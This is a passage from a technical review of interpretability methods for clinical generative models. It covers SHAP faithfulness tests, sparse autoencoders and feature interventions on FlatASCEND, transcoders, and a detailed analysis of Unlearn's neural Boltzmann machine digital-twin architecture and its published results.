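Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that faithfulness is testable, and that most of the failures above were found by testing for it. A developer can use an attribution to predict how the model's output will change when an input changes, then rerun the model to check. If SHAP attributes three points of a patient's decline to a biomarker, replacing that biomarker's value with a typical one should move the forecast by about three points, allowing for interactions with other inputs. Running this test on a few hundred patients would give a fidelity score for the model at hand, which is more useful than a pooled score from retinal photographs.

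Simulated data allow a stricter test because the right answer is known. Zhang and colleagues evaluated GITO's forecasts on 10,000 artificial cancer patients whose tumours grew according to an explicit equation. The same patients could be used to test whether an attribution method recovers each treatment's contribution, which can be calculated from the equation. An easier but cruder test is to add a column of random numbers to a real dataset. A method fails this test if it assigns that column a large share of the attribution.

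Bilodeau and colleagues draw a related lesson from their theorem. Once a question is stated exactly, running the model many times can answer it better than a general-purpose attribution method. For example, to test whether a slightly lower value of *a* would improve the forecast, one can lower *a* slightly and rerun the model. This is practical for clinical generative models because the smaller ones can produce a thousand futures quickly. However, the changed patient must remain plausible, and the answer applies only to the model.

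The other defence is that attributions can be useful without being accurate. If a variable that records which hospital a patient attended gets a quarter of the total weight, something is wrong whether the correct share is 15% or 35%, and the developer knows where to start looking. Shmatko and colleagues used approximate methods of this kind to find biases in Delphi-2M.

This is a good argument for running them. A large share for an input that ought to be irrelevant is a reason to investigate, but a small share is weak evidence that the model does not use the input. The imputation network may be able to restore the input from a near-duplicate, or the input may affect only the spread of the model's outputs.

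## Can a trained model's internal features be read?

SHAP and attention weights relate a patient's inputs to a forecast. To get from inputs to forecast, a transformer turns each event in the record into an *activation vector*, a list of a few hundred numbers. Each layer revises the vector, and the model computes the forecast from the final version. Someone who could read these vectors would see what information about the patient the model had encoded before making the forecast.

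The numbers inside a trained model are hard to interpret individually because, as *Glyph* (2026) notes of clinical foundation models, each one typically mixes several unrelated clinical concepts. The usual explanation is that a network must represent more facts than it has numbers, so it represents each fact as a *direction*, meaning a pattern across many numbers. Only a few facts apply at any moment, so the patterns seldom interfere. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is trained to recover these directions.

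### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let *h* be an activation vector. The autoencoder computes

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}},\, K), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder (the matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> and the offsets *b*<sub>enc</sub>) gives *h* a score on each of several thousand features, many more than *h* has entries. TopK keeps the *K* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the remaining features' directions, which are columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub>, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise the reconstruction loss ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², without using clinical labels. Somebody names each feature afterwards by looking at the events that activate it most.

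This method is still post-hoc, even though it looks inside the model, because it leaves the patient model unchanged, whereas a concept bottleneck forces the forecast through its named concepts. The autoencoder's loss also depends only on *h*. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) stresses that this objective covers one layer's activations but not the later computations that use them. For example, *h* could strongly encode a patient's hospital even if no later layer used that information. The autoencoder would need a feature for the hospital to rebuild *h* well, but that feature would not affect the forecast.

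### What the features of FlatASCEND look like

FlatASCEND is a generative transformer with 14.5 million parameters that samples a patient's next clinical event and the time until it happens. In *FlatASCEND* (2026), Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath represent each event as one token, such as a troponin result in the top fifth of values. Their companion paper, *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), decomposes the model using separate autoencoders trained at ten points in the network, on intensive-care data (MIMIC-IV) and on outpatient data (INSPECT). Each autoencoder expands 384 numbers into 3,072 features, of which 16 are active for any event.

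At layer 0, the input, 45.7% of the INSPECT features respond to a single type of token, and the average feature responds to 2.9 types. At layer 6, only 0.5% respond to a single type, and the average is 29.9. The features capture practically all of the variance in the activations at layer 0, but 85% at layer 6 on INSPECT and 90% on MIMIC-IV, so anyone who reads only the features misses any information in the remaining 10–15%.

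Sainsbury and colleagues describe this change as a progression from tokens to clinical concepts, but their numbers show only that features respond to more token types at deeper layers. Attention mixes events together, so this should happen in almost any transformer, possibly including one with random weights. The study doesn't report a control with random weights. That control matters because autoencoders trained on randomly initialised transformers can still produce features with plausible descriptions, according to earlier work cited in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026).

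*SAE-Audit* (2026) ran a related control on a language model that predicts clinical trial results, comparing its trained autoencoder with an untrained, random dictionary of the same size. The trained features detected 58 expert-annotated attributes, the random ones 19, and the model's raw neurons 5. Training the dictionary clearly helps, but a person searching thousands of random directions would also have found 19 attributes to name.

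Some of FlatASCEND's features appear to match clinical concepts. Feature 2187, at layer 6 on MIMIC-IV, responds most often to high troponin, a sign of heart muscle damage (30% of its activations), and also to high white-cell counts and electrolyte replacement. It predicted death better than any other single feature. Feature 696 combines three kinds of sedative and painkiller that patients on ventilators receive together. Sainsbury and colleagues picked their case studies from features that scored high for staying within one clinical category, so these examples are more clinically coherent than the average feature.

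### Would the same features come back?

Training a network starts from random numbers set by a *seed*. Sainsbury and colleagues trained the autoencoder with three seeds on the same activations, paired up the features, and counted two as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). At layer 6, 21% of the features matched across the runs. Even at layer 0, only 42% matched, perhaps because 3,072 features are far more than are needed to describe 220 types of token, and the extra ones can point in different directions in each run.

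So about four in five features at layer 6 would not reappear if someone ran the training again. The paper doesn't report whether the troponin feature would. The 21% figure comes from outpatient data, while the troponin feature comes from intensive care data.

Sainsbury and colleagues compare their result with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B. Sainsbury and colleagues attribute the gap to FlatASCEND's smaller size and vocabulary. These differences may explain it, but reproducibility also varies widely between setups.

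 Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

They also found that the unstable features differed from run to run but together covered much the same region of the activation space each time, which is a reason not to treat the missing features as pure noise. For example, suppose one run finds three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another finds (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). The second set is also at right angles to one another and spans the same space. But the highest cosine similarity between a feature from the first run and one from the second is 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7.

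This doesn't make a named feature reliable, because clinicians read individual features, not subspaces. It does suggest a simple precaution of training several autoencoders and naming only the stable features, meaning those that recur. In GPT-2, removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

### Predicting death, and the end-of-stay leak

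To find out how much clinical information the features hold, Sainsbury and colleagues averaged each patient's feature scores over all events and trained a logistic regression to predict death from the averages. They did the same with the original 384 numbers (the dense activations) and with counts of each token. The table gives the AUROC for each. eICU-CRD is a third dataset, from intensive-care units in 208 hospitals.

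| Data and observation window | Sparse features | Dense activations | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| MIMIC-IV, whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU-CRD, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| eICU-CRD, whole stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| INSPECT, first year, deaths within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| INSPECT, whole record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |

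Sparse features perform best on all three datasets when the whole record is used. With the early window, they perform worse than the dense activations on all three, and worse than token counts on MIMIC-IV and INSPECT.

The reversal comes from leakage. The last hours of a fatal stay contain orders for comfort care, the withdrawal of treatment and the laboratory results of a dying patient, so a regression that uses them is detecting deaths that the staff already expected. Sparse features probably suit this task because a feature that is active only for one such event still stands out after averaging, while averaging dense activations mixes the event's signal with everything else. The token for death may also have leaked. The paper states that the token counts exclude it, but doesn't state this for the other two inputs. If it stayed in, a single feature that detected it could account for most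 of an AUROC of 0.997.

Sainsbury and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat the early windows as the real test. They also found that sparse features suit discrete events such as death, while dense activations suit quantities such as length of stay. A further check showed that the advantage for mortality grows as more features are allowed to be active. Both analyses used whole records, so their results could partly reflect the leak.

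None of these figures shows what FlatASCEND does with its features. The researchers trained the logistic regression as a new model, which FlatASCEND never runs. A low AUROC means the decomposition lost information about death, but even a high one would have shown only that the information was there.

### Removing the INR features

An intervention is a more direct test. Warfarin slows clotting and so raises the INR, a measure of clotting time. In the first FlatASCEND paper, Sainsbury and colleagues tested whether the model reproduces this effect. They inserted warfarin into one copy of a patient's history and a comparison drug into another, then simulated many futures from each. Across 500 patients, warfarin raised the simulated INR by 0.052 more than the comparison drug did, on a scale where 1 is the step from one quintile of INR values to the next. The effect was small but statistically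 significant.

The second paper picked features that respond to high INR results, set them to zero, and reran the comparison with 200 patients and 200 simulated futures per arm. If the model relies on these features to link warfarin with INR, the effect should shrink.

The obvious way to delete a feature is to replace *h* with a reconstruction that lacks it. But the reconstruction is about 10% wrong at every position anyway, and that error swamps the effect of one feature. Their *delta mode* adds only the difference between two reconstructions to the original vector:

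$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z \odot m) - W_{\text{dec}}\,z,$$

where *m* is 0 for the deleted features and 1 for the others. If nothing is deleted, *h′* equals *h* exactly. This cut the noise by a factor of about 86, and other teams could adopt it whatever one makes of the results.

The results are changes in the warfarin effect, so a negative number means the effect shrank. The controls deleted the same number of features, chosen at random, and were repeated with 10 to 20 different sets.

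| Intervention | INR features | Random features, mean | Random features, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, full reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, delta mode | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, delta mode | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, scaled attenuation | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

The result for the INR features does not fall clearly outside the random range in any row, and Sainsbury and colleagues call the findings suggestive but not formally significant. They also report that the INR features had a larger effect than the random mean in three of the four experiments. In one of those three, shown in the first row, deleting the features made the warfarin effect stronger, which is the wrong direction by the paper's definition. Only the two experiments at layer 9 show an effect larger than the random mean in the expected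 direction.

The design was unlikely to give a clear answer. With 10 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or 0.09. Two hundred patients were also too few. An earlier analysis of warfarin and INR, which used a different measure of the effect, found no significant effect with 200 patients (p = 0.717) but did find one with 1,500. The change in the last row, −0.140, is more than twice the size of the original effect, 0.052. If the baseline was similar in these 200 patients, the intervention reversed the link between warfarin and INR instead of removing it, and deleting random features would have been enough to cancel the link.

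### Two related methods, on predictive models

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, try to make the features more readable from the start. Each of their 1,280 features has a small set of clinical variables and up to four time windows, or islands, in which it can be active. A feature might cover lactate and blood-pressure drugs between hours 10 and 20 of a stay. A separate network selects the islands that matter for a given patient's prediction. The five models they explain predict death, readmission or a long stay from 48 hours of data, and none of them is generative.

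Their intervention worked better than the one on FlatASCEND. Deleting the 26 top-ranked features moved the predicted risk by 17 percentage points on average, compared with about 10 points for 26 features taken in random order from the same selected set of 64. This suggests that the ranking carries information about what the prediction depends on. The experiment is also much easier than the one on FlatASCEND, because the output is one number with no simulation noise.

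Reproducibility also looks better. Across seeds, 77% of matched features shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% of random pairs. This figure isn't comparable with FlatASCEND's 21%, which is based on a stricter measure. The correlation between how strongly matched features responded to the same patients was only 0.41, so features from two runs can share most of their main variables and still differ considerably in which patients they respond to.

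Some of the readability comes from the training penalties, one of which encourages each feature to keep to a single organ system. When Yeo and colleagues removed the time windows and this organisation by organ system, the share of features that kept to one system fell from 92% to 37%, while faithfulness hardly changed. A feature that covers only the kidneys is therefore weak evidence that the model itself groups kidney-related information together. Four clinicians rated the features' labels, which a language model had written, 4.1 to 4.4 out of 5 on average. But a feature labelled as severe metabolic acidosis also includes a type of insulin, possibly because many of those patients had diabetes.

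*INTERVenE* (Oded and Shahar, 2026) uses *transcoders*, each of which imitates one processing step inside the network. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder works through a few active features, but it predicts the step's output from the step's input instead of reconstructing its own input. INTERVenE has two versions, one that generates a patient's future events and one that only predicts risks. Oded and Shahar fitted the transcoders to the risk-prediction version, so this isn't evidence about a generative model either.

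Oded and Shahar multiply each transcoder feature's activation by the gradient of the risk with respect to it, then add up the results for each input event. Over 300 patients, severely low albumin contributed most to the predicted risk of death, followed by rising liver enzymes. Both make clinical sense. Because the sum runs over all the features, the result doesn't show what individual features contribute. The readable names belong to the inputs, which a medical knowledge base had already labelled. The method is therefore a gradient-based attribution that takes a different route through the network. They describe the scores as local sensitivity and leave their stability across random initialisations to future work.

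### What would show that the model uses a feature

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) requires a faithful interpretation to have a causal link to the model's behaviour, verified by intervention. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a mechanistic explanation should correctly predict new examples. The evidence so far shows that the troponin feature responds to high troponin and that patients who have the feature die more often. Both findings would hold even if FlatASCEND computed the feature and never used it afterwards.

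A convincing test would start with a prediction, made in advance, about a feature that recurs across seeds. For instance, deleting the troponin feature should lower the simulated death rate of patients with heart damage without changing the rate for other patients. Adding it to the activations of patients without heart damage should raise their simulated death rate. Checking that other patients are unaffected matters because almost any large enough disturbance will change the death rate somehow.

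Controls that delete random features need to match the size of the disturbance as well as the number of features. On average, a FlatASCEND feature is active for only 16 in 3,072 events, about 0.5%, so deleting a random one often changes nothing. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), which studies a language model that triages patients, handles this better. It matched its random features by magnitude and measured how much the deletion changed the activations. The change averaged about 0.4%, too little to affect the model's output. Without this measurement, readers could not have known that the paper's null result was uninformative. A null result can also mean that other features carry the same information, as with the duplicated blood test.

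Even a feature that passes may reflect clinicians' habits rather than biology. FlatASCEND simulates *higher* glucose after insulin because doctors give insulin to patients whose glucose is high.

The main obstacle for generative models is the amount of computation required. One run of the warfarin comparison with 200 patients takes 80,000 simulated futures. With 1,500 patients and 99 random controls, enough for a p-value of 0.01, the total is 60 million. A first step that needs less computation would be to skip the simulation and measure how deleting a feature changes the probability that the next event is a high INR, which a transformer outputs directly. This would detect features with an immediate effect but miss those that act through a chain of later events.

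## How does a patient model built from separate components work?

Sainsbury and colleagues had to search FlatASCEND for features after training and then work out what each one did, whereas Unlearn's designers gave each component of their digital twin generator a job before training. One network fills in missing values, another predicts the centre of the distribution, two more set its precision and its correlations, and a fifth predicts when an event such as death will happen. *Digital Twin Generators for Disease Modeling* gives interpretability as one reason for this modular design. One component is easier to interpret than the paper claims, and others are harder.

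This example uses the patient with Alzheimer's disease from the first section. Her ADAS-Cog score is 20, where higher is worse, and her twin for month 12 has a mean score of 25 with a standard deviation of 6. Her numbers are invented, but the equations are Unlearn's.

### Earlier and later versions

Unlearn's earlier twins came from a *conditional restricted Boltzmann machine*, which links the measured variables to hidden two-valued units through a grid of weights and takes the patient's earlier data as context. According to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, the developers trained the original Alzheimer's model on data from 1,909 participants in the placebo arms of 28 trials. The model reproduced the correlations between variables well (R² of 0.82 to 0.91) but predicted one person's change over 18 months only modestly well. *Introducing Neural Boltzmann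 Machines* (Fisher, 2023) reports that the model handled only fixed time steps, ran slowly, and was hard to train and modify.

Lang, Loukianov and Fisher (2023), in *Neural Boltzmann Machines*, replaced each parameter of the earlier model with a neural network that computes it from the patient's data. This in effect gives every patient a separate small Boltzmann machine.

The 2024 paper still seems to be the fullest public account of the clinical version. Unlearn (2025) cites it for the architecture in a slide deck. Unlearn's *The scientific intelligence layer for clinical development* describes the current model for ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), trained on more than 13,600 participants, as a neural Boltzmann machine. The company's announcements are mostly about data. D'Angelo and Fuller (2024) report that the Alzheimer's training set grew from about 25,000 to 27,000 patients, and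 Unlearn's *AD Model Update* (2026) reports that the model now also forecasts p-tau217, a blood marker.

### The energy function

Let *y* be the outcomes at the next visit, *x* the patient's current measurements and fixed characteristics, and *h* the hidden units, each of which is −1 or +1. The joint energy is

$$U(y, h \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-f)^{T}P\,(y-f) - (y-f)^{T}W h - b^{T}h.$$

Networks compute *f*, *P* and *W* from *x* and the two visit times. The vector *f* has one entry per outcome, and *P* is a diagonal matrix with one precision per outcome. *W* has a row for each outcome and a column for each hidden unit. A nonzero *b* in the last term would bias each hidden unit towards one of its two values, but Unlearn sets *b* to zero for simplicity.

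The first term raises the energy as *y* moves away from *f*, which makes values far from *f* less likely. The energy rises faster for outcomes with high precision. The second term lowers the energy when several outcomes move away from *f* together in a pattern that matches the hidden units.

Nobody observes *h*, so the model sums over both values of every unit. Since *e*<sup>*a*</sup> + *e*<sup>−*a*</sup> = 2 cosh *a*, the sum has a simple form, and the marginal energy (apart from a constant) is

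$$U(y \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-f)^{T}P\,(y-f) - \sum_j \log\cosh\!\big(\big[W^{T}(y-f)\big]_j\big).$$

The 2024 paper omits the transpose on *W* from this formula, so the dimensions don't match. Lang and colleagues give the correct version.

### Filling in missing values

Suppose the patient never had a spinal tap, so her record has no value for tau protein in spinal fluid. The networks for *f*, *P* and *W* can't accept missing values, so the imputer fills them in. The imputer is an autoencoder with a two-layer encoder and a two-layer decoder. It sets the missing entries to zero, then compresses the record and rebuilds it. It keeps every measured value and takes only the missing ones from the rebuilt copy. It processes each visit separately and ignores time.

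Unlearn changed how it handles missing data within a year. Unlearn (2023) described a "missing attention" layer that passed information about the pattern of gaps to later layers. A month later, Fisher (2023) wrote in *Creating Patients' Digital Twins with Neural Boltzmann Machines for Clinical Timeseries* that joint training would teach the imputer to fill gaps in a way that improved the forecasts. The 2024 design instead trains the imputer only on how well it reconstructs measured values, to keep patterns of missing data out of the forecasts.

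This makes the imputer easier to interpret. When an imputer is trained to improve the forecast, its tau values can drift away from any plausible level and come to encode something else. In the 2024 model, the imputed value is an estimate of tau, and a developer can check it by hiding known values and comparing them with the imputed ones.

The later networks receive the completed record without any flag for what was missing. If half of the patient's tests were absent, the precision network would use the imputed values as if they were measurements and would have no direct way to widen her forecast. According to the 2026 announcement, p-tau217 still gives prognostic information about other outcomes when it is the only input. If the newer model keeps this design, its imputer fills in every other input from that one blood marker, and the forecast doesn't show that those inputs were imputed.

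The paper's example twin of the 80-year-old man may show the effect of a poor guess at a missing value. Several parts of his dementia rating are missing at baseline, including home life and hobbies and community affairs, both scored from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). His twin's average for home life and hobbies rises from 1.4 at three months to 2.7 at two years, while the average for community affairs stays between 0.0 and 0.1 throughout. A man so impaired at home is unlikely to have almost no impairment in community affairs. A bad imputed starting value for community affairs would produce this pattern, but the table doesn't include the imputed values.

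### Predicting the centre

The network for *f* consists of a predictor and a corrector. The predictor *g* takes the baseline record and a time *t*. It has three blocks, each of which adds to its input a learned linear function of that input, multiplied by *t*, and then compresses large values. At *t* = 0 the blocks add nothing, so the forecast starts close to the baseline and moves away from it as *t* increases. For this patient, *g* predicts 22 at 6 months and 25 at 12 months.

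She then scores 26 at her six-month visit, four points worse than predicted. Fisher explains what should happen next with a patient's weight. If the model predicted 160 pounds on day 90 and the scale showed 175, its forecast for day 91 is probably too low as well. How much of the error carries over depends on the gap between the visits. With the error defined as observed minus predicted, the correction is

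$$f(t_{\text{future}}) = g(t_{\text{future}}) + e^{-\lambda\,(t_{\text{future}}-t_{\text{current}})}\,\big[y(t_{\text{current}}) - g(t_{\text{current}})\big].$$

If the decay factor over six months is 0.5, her forecast for month 12 becomes 25 + 0.5 × (26 − 22) = 27.

Unlearn's own formulas use the opposite sign. The 2024 paper adds the decay factor times *q*(*g* − *y*), where *q* is a learned linear layer. The company's June 2023 blog post subtracts *A*(*y* − *g*), where *A* is a learned factor. The two expressions are algebraically the same, and with a positive factor of 0.5 both give 23, which would move the forecast away from what the patient has just shown. Fisher's description in words has the same problem. Taken literally, with almost no decay overnight, it would predict about 145 pounds for somebody who weighed 175 the day before.

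This does no harm in practice because training can make the learned *q* and *A* negative. To get 27, *q* must multiply by −1, or *A* must equal −0.5. But a developer who expected persistent errors to appear as positive weights in the trained corrector would interpret every weight backwards.

The corrector's linear layer can also mix outcomes, so a surprising memory score can change the forecast for daily living. However, the model uses only the latest visit, so once the six-month results arrive, what happened at month three affects the forecast only through any trace of it in the six-month scores.

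### Why *f* is exactly the mean

The 2024 paper states that the mean of the distribution has no closed form and that *f* heavily influences it. This is right for the general model, but when *b* = 0 the mean is *f*. Replacing *y* − *f* by its negative leaves the marginal energy unchanged, because the first term is quadratic and the cosh in the second is an even function. The distribution is therefore symmetric about *f*.

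A nonzero hidden bias *b* would make the mean differ from the network's output *f*. For one outcome and one hidden unit, the mean would be *f* + (*W*/*P*) tanh *b*. If *W*/*P* is 3 points and *b* is 0.5, the mean is 1.4 points above *f*. Unlearn left out this bias for simplicity, so *f* is exactly the mean.

In a trial, the model starts from baseline data alone, so the score of 26 at six months would be one of its own samples, and other simulated futures would have 20 or 23. Because the corrector in the published experiments is linear, these deviations average out. A developer can therefore compute the twin's mean at any visit from the predictor and corrector, without sampling. If the corrector has no error to pass on at baseline and no constant offset, that mean is *g*. Explaining why this patient's average is 25 does not require the Boltzmann machine.

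The drawback is that the model's distribution for a single step must be symmetric. It gives the patient the same chance of scoring ten points above the forecast as ten points below, although people with Alzheimer's disease rarely improve that much. Some skew can develop over several visits, since *P* and *W* depend on the current state and sicker simulated patients may get wider distributions. The problem is more obvious near the end of a scale. The 80-year-old man starts with a comprehension score of 0, the best possible, and his twin's score at three months is 0.1 ± 0.7. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation has about 44% of its area below zero, so nearly half of the samples are impossible scores unless a later step clips them.

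### Spread and correlation

According to the paper, *P* "heavily influences" the spread and *W* "heavily influences" the correlations. Neither fully determines its quantity, as the smallest possible example shows.

Take one outcome and one hidden unit, with *P* = 0.04, *W* = 0.12 and the corrected forecast of 27. Given the hidden unit, the outcome follows a normal distribution:

$$y \mid h \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(f + \frac{W}{P}\,h,\; \frac{1}{P}\right).$$

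Its variance is 1/0.04 = 25, and its centre is 27 + 3 = 30 when *h* is +1 and 27 − 3 = 24 when *h* is −1. Both are equally likely. The total variance is

$$\frac{1}{P} + \left(\frac{W}{P}\right)^2 = 25 + 9 = 34,$$

which makes the standard deviation 5.8. Someone who read only *P* would have said 5.

The gap can be much larger. With *W* = 0.4 and the same *P*, the variance is 125 and the standard deviation is 11.2. The distribution then has two humps, near 17 and 37. The mean is still 27, but a score of 27 is only about a quarter as likely as a score at either hump. Lang and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. For one outcome and one hidden unit, it is *W*² < *P*. They scale down the output of the weight network to help meet this condition, but the energy function does not enforce it.

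The corrector also adds to the spread. Suppose the variance of her simulated scores at six months is 8. Each deviation carries forward at half its size, which adds 0.5² × 8 = 2 to the variance at month 12. If *P* and *W* are the same in every simulated future, the total variance from the three components is 36, which gives the standard deviation of 6 in her twin.

Correlations are simpler, at least within one step. If *W* were zero, outcomes at the next visit would be independent given *x*, because *P* is diagonal. Suppose the model also includes a daily-living score on which higher is better, with a variance of 16 from its own precision, and the same hidden unit lowers it by 2 points whenever it raises the ADAS-Cog by 3. The covariance is 3 × (−2) = −6, the variances are 34 and 20, and the correlation is −6/√680, or −0.23. Simulated patients with worse memory now tend to cope worse at home,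 as they should. But a larger *W* also widens both distributions, so training has to adjust *P* whenever it strengthens a link.

Given only the baseline, a correlation between outcomes at a later visit can come from the corrector as well as from *W*, because the corrector carries earlier deviations forward and can mix outcomes. Across a whole trial, it can also come from differences between patients, since those with poor forecasts for memory tend to have poor forecasts for daily living too. A correlation in the simulated data therefore isn't enough to show that *W* produced it.

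### How the interval changes *P* and *W*

Both matrices also depend on the time between visits. The published formula for one entry of *P* can be rearranged to give the variance it contributes:

$$\frac{1}{P} = e^{-\beta}\Big[1 + \big(1 - e^{-|\lambda|\Delta t}\big)\,e^{\,p(x)}\Big],$$

where Δ*t* is the interval, *β* and *λ* are learned constants, and *p*(*x*) is the output of the precision network. Suppose *e*<sup>−*β*</sup> is 4, *e*<sup>*p*</sup> is 10.5, and the decay factor is 0.5 after six months. An interval close to zero gives a variance of 4, which one can think of as the noise in the test itself. Six months gives 25, and a very long interval gives 46. This is a sensible shape, and every number in it has a plain interpretation.

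The weight matrix is *W* = *e*<sup>−*λ*Δ*t*</sup> *w*(*x*), so it shrinks as the interval grows if *λ* is positive. If its decay factor also halves every six months, the *W* of 0.12 at six months falls to 0.015 at 24 months. The hidden unit's share of the variance drops from 26% to 1%, and the correlations it produces nearly disappear.

So for the same patient, a simulation that jumps from baseline straight to month 24 could give nearly independent outcomes at that date, while one that passes through eight quarterly visits would build up correlations. Training penalizes inconsistency between direct and two-stage forecasts, but only for the predictor *g*. Training may keep *λ* small enough for the difference not to matter, since the training data include pairs of visits at many different intervals, but the published results don't show whether it does. Anyone who reads *W* has to know the visit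 schedule that goes with it.

### Drawing one future

The model can't sample from the marginal distribution directly, so it uses *Gibbs sampling*, which alternates between the hidden units and the outcomes. For the one-unit example it starts at *y* = *f* = 27. There the hidden unit has no preference, so a fair coin decides; say it lands on +1. The model then draws *y* from a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 5, and gets 33. This is 6 points above *f*, and the chance that the hidden unit is +1 in the next round is

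$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2 \times 0.12 \times 6}} \approx 0.81.$$

When there are many outcomes and hidden units, each round updates all the hidden units together and then all the outcomes. Unlearn found that 16 rounds or fewer were generally enough. The model keeps the last *y* as the state at that visit, discards *h* and moves on to the next visit. The twin consists of a thousand repetitions of this process.

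Starting from *f* keeps the average of the samples correct after any number of rounds, because the first coin toss is fair and every later step preserves the symmetry. The paper doesn't mention this benefit. If the chain is too short, the errors will be in the spread and the correlations, so checking the means wouldn't reveal them.

### The time of death is a separate model

For diseases with an event to predict, such as death in ALS, a further network takes the imputed baseline record and returns a single number *a*(*x*). The time *T* until the event follows

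$$\log T = a(x) + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

where *ε* is random noise with a fixed distribution and *σ* is one learned constant. This is an accelerated failure time model. Raising *a*(*x*) by 0.69 doubles every predicted time, which makes it the easiest of the outputs to interpret. But *σ* is the same for everybody, so the model can't represent one patient's survival as proportionally more uncertain than another's.

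The paper calls this a "bolt-on" and says that the event network is disconnected from the forecasts of symptoms. Suppose a man with ALS loses most of his ability to breathe by month six in one simulated future and stays stable in another. His chance of dying in month seven is the same in both, because the event network uses only his baseline data. The survival curve for a whole group can still be accurate, and the separation makes it easy to trace an error in that curve to one network. But individual trajectories can't show how decline leads to death, because the model leaves out that link. Unlearn defends the design on practical grounds, saying that predicting death as the point where a declining variable crosses a threshold did not work well.

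### What the weights themselves show

Knowing what *f* means doesn't explain how the network computed 25. The three blocks of *g* contain thousands of weights, none of which has a clinical label.

In the published experiments, the networks for *P* and *W* are simpler than the design requires. Each is a single linear layer applied to the normalised inputs, which is close to an ordinary regression. For the Alzheimer's model, a developer could list 76 coefficients to see which inputs widen the forecast for the ADAS-Cog, which an attribution of the mean cannot show. Normalisation makes the coefficients slightly harder to interpret because it rescales each input by the spread of the whole record.

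The hidden units are harder to interpret. A column of *W* records which outcomes one unit moves together, so a column with large entries for memory and orientation might suggest a general cognitive factor. Each column requires 76 × 54 = 4,104 weights, and the whole Alzheimer's model has about 130,000, so the links among 1,431 pairs of outcomes come from at most about 30 hidden units, which is few enough to examine one by one. But flipping the sign of a column and of its hidden unit leaves the distribution unchanged, and so does reordering the columns. In a statement like "Unit 7 raises the memory score", both the unit's number and the direction of its effect are therefore arbitrary and could differ in another training run. The columns also change with *x*, so the same unit can link different outcomes in different patients.

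A network's position in the diagram also doesn't guarantee that it performs its intended function. Lang and colleagues found that without a larger penalty on the size of *W*, the model tended to stop using *f* and *P* and to model everything, badly, with *W*. They recommend a penalty of 1.0 on *W* and 0.5 on the others. In the clinical models, Unlearn tuned the penalties separately for each network and ended up with values between 0.1 and 0.5, but didn't report whether *W* got the largest. Unlearn did add a loss term, absent from the 2023 version, that trains *g* to predict outcomes by comparing it directly with the observed ones. However, the term multiplies each squared error by the precision, so unless Unlearn blocks the gradient there, it also pushes the precision network to overstate uncertainty.

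Lang and colleagues tested their version on images of handwritten digits and clothes, where anyone can inspect the parts. The centre network produced the basic shape of a shoe or a coat, and the precision network put most of the variation at the edges. The clinical paper has no equivalent pictures. Its explainability section uses masking and SHAP, which would work just as well on a model without separate components.

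### The published results

Unlearn trained the same architecture on 13 diseases, with 153,637 patients and 485,305 visits in total. Five of the models show the range:

| Disease | Patients | Outcomes | Parameters | Parameters per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 2,199 | 91 | 221,000 | 100 |
| ALS | 10,887 | 50 | 115,000 | 11 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 25,212 | 54 | 130,000 | 5 |
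| Atopic dermatitis | 1,925 | 6 | 6,000 | 3 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 70,873 | 37 | 87,000 | 1 |

A model's size depends on the number of variables and has little to do with the amount of data. The Parkinson's model is the largest of the 13 but has one of the smaller datasets, so it depends most on the penalties to prevent overfitting.

For one key outcome per disease, the correlation between observed values and the twins' means was 0.3 to 0.5 in nearly all the neurodegenerative diseases and 0.5 to 0.7 in the immunological and general ones. The means therefore account for about 25% to 49% of the variation between patients in the immunological and general diseases. Predicted averages and standard deviations were close to the observed ones across outcomes and visits. Predicted correlations between outcomes at the same visit were also close to the observed ones, with the largest deviations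 among weak correlations.

These checks cover the centre, the spread and the links between outcomes. They don't include a plot of the correlation between one visit and the next, which the corrector is meant to reproduce, although Unlearn considered such correlations when it tuned the models.

All of these results come from the developer. Unlearn used five-fold cross-validation, in which a model trained on four fifths of the patients forecasts the remaining fifth. It used the same procedure to choose the settings, so the reported figures are probably somewhat too favourable. Unlearn made that choice largely by judgement, weighing errors, calibration and correlations, because no single metric measures the quality of a multivariate twin. The paper describes the selection as "admittedly subjective". It also doesn't state whether Unlearn kept whole studies together when dividing the patients.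 If it didn't, the held-out patients came from the same trials as the training patients, which is an easier test than a new trial. In slides from 2025, Unlearn calls generalisation to new studies a key dimension of performance.

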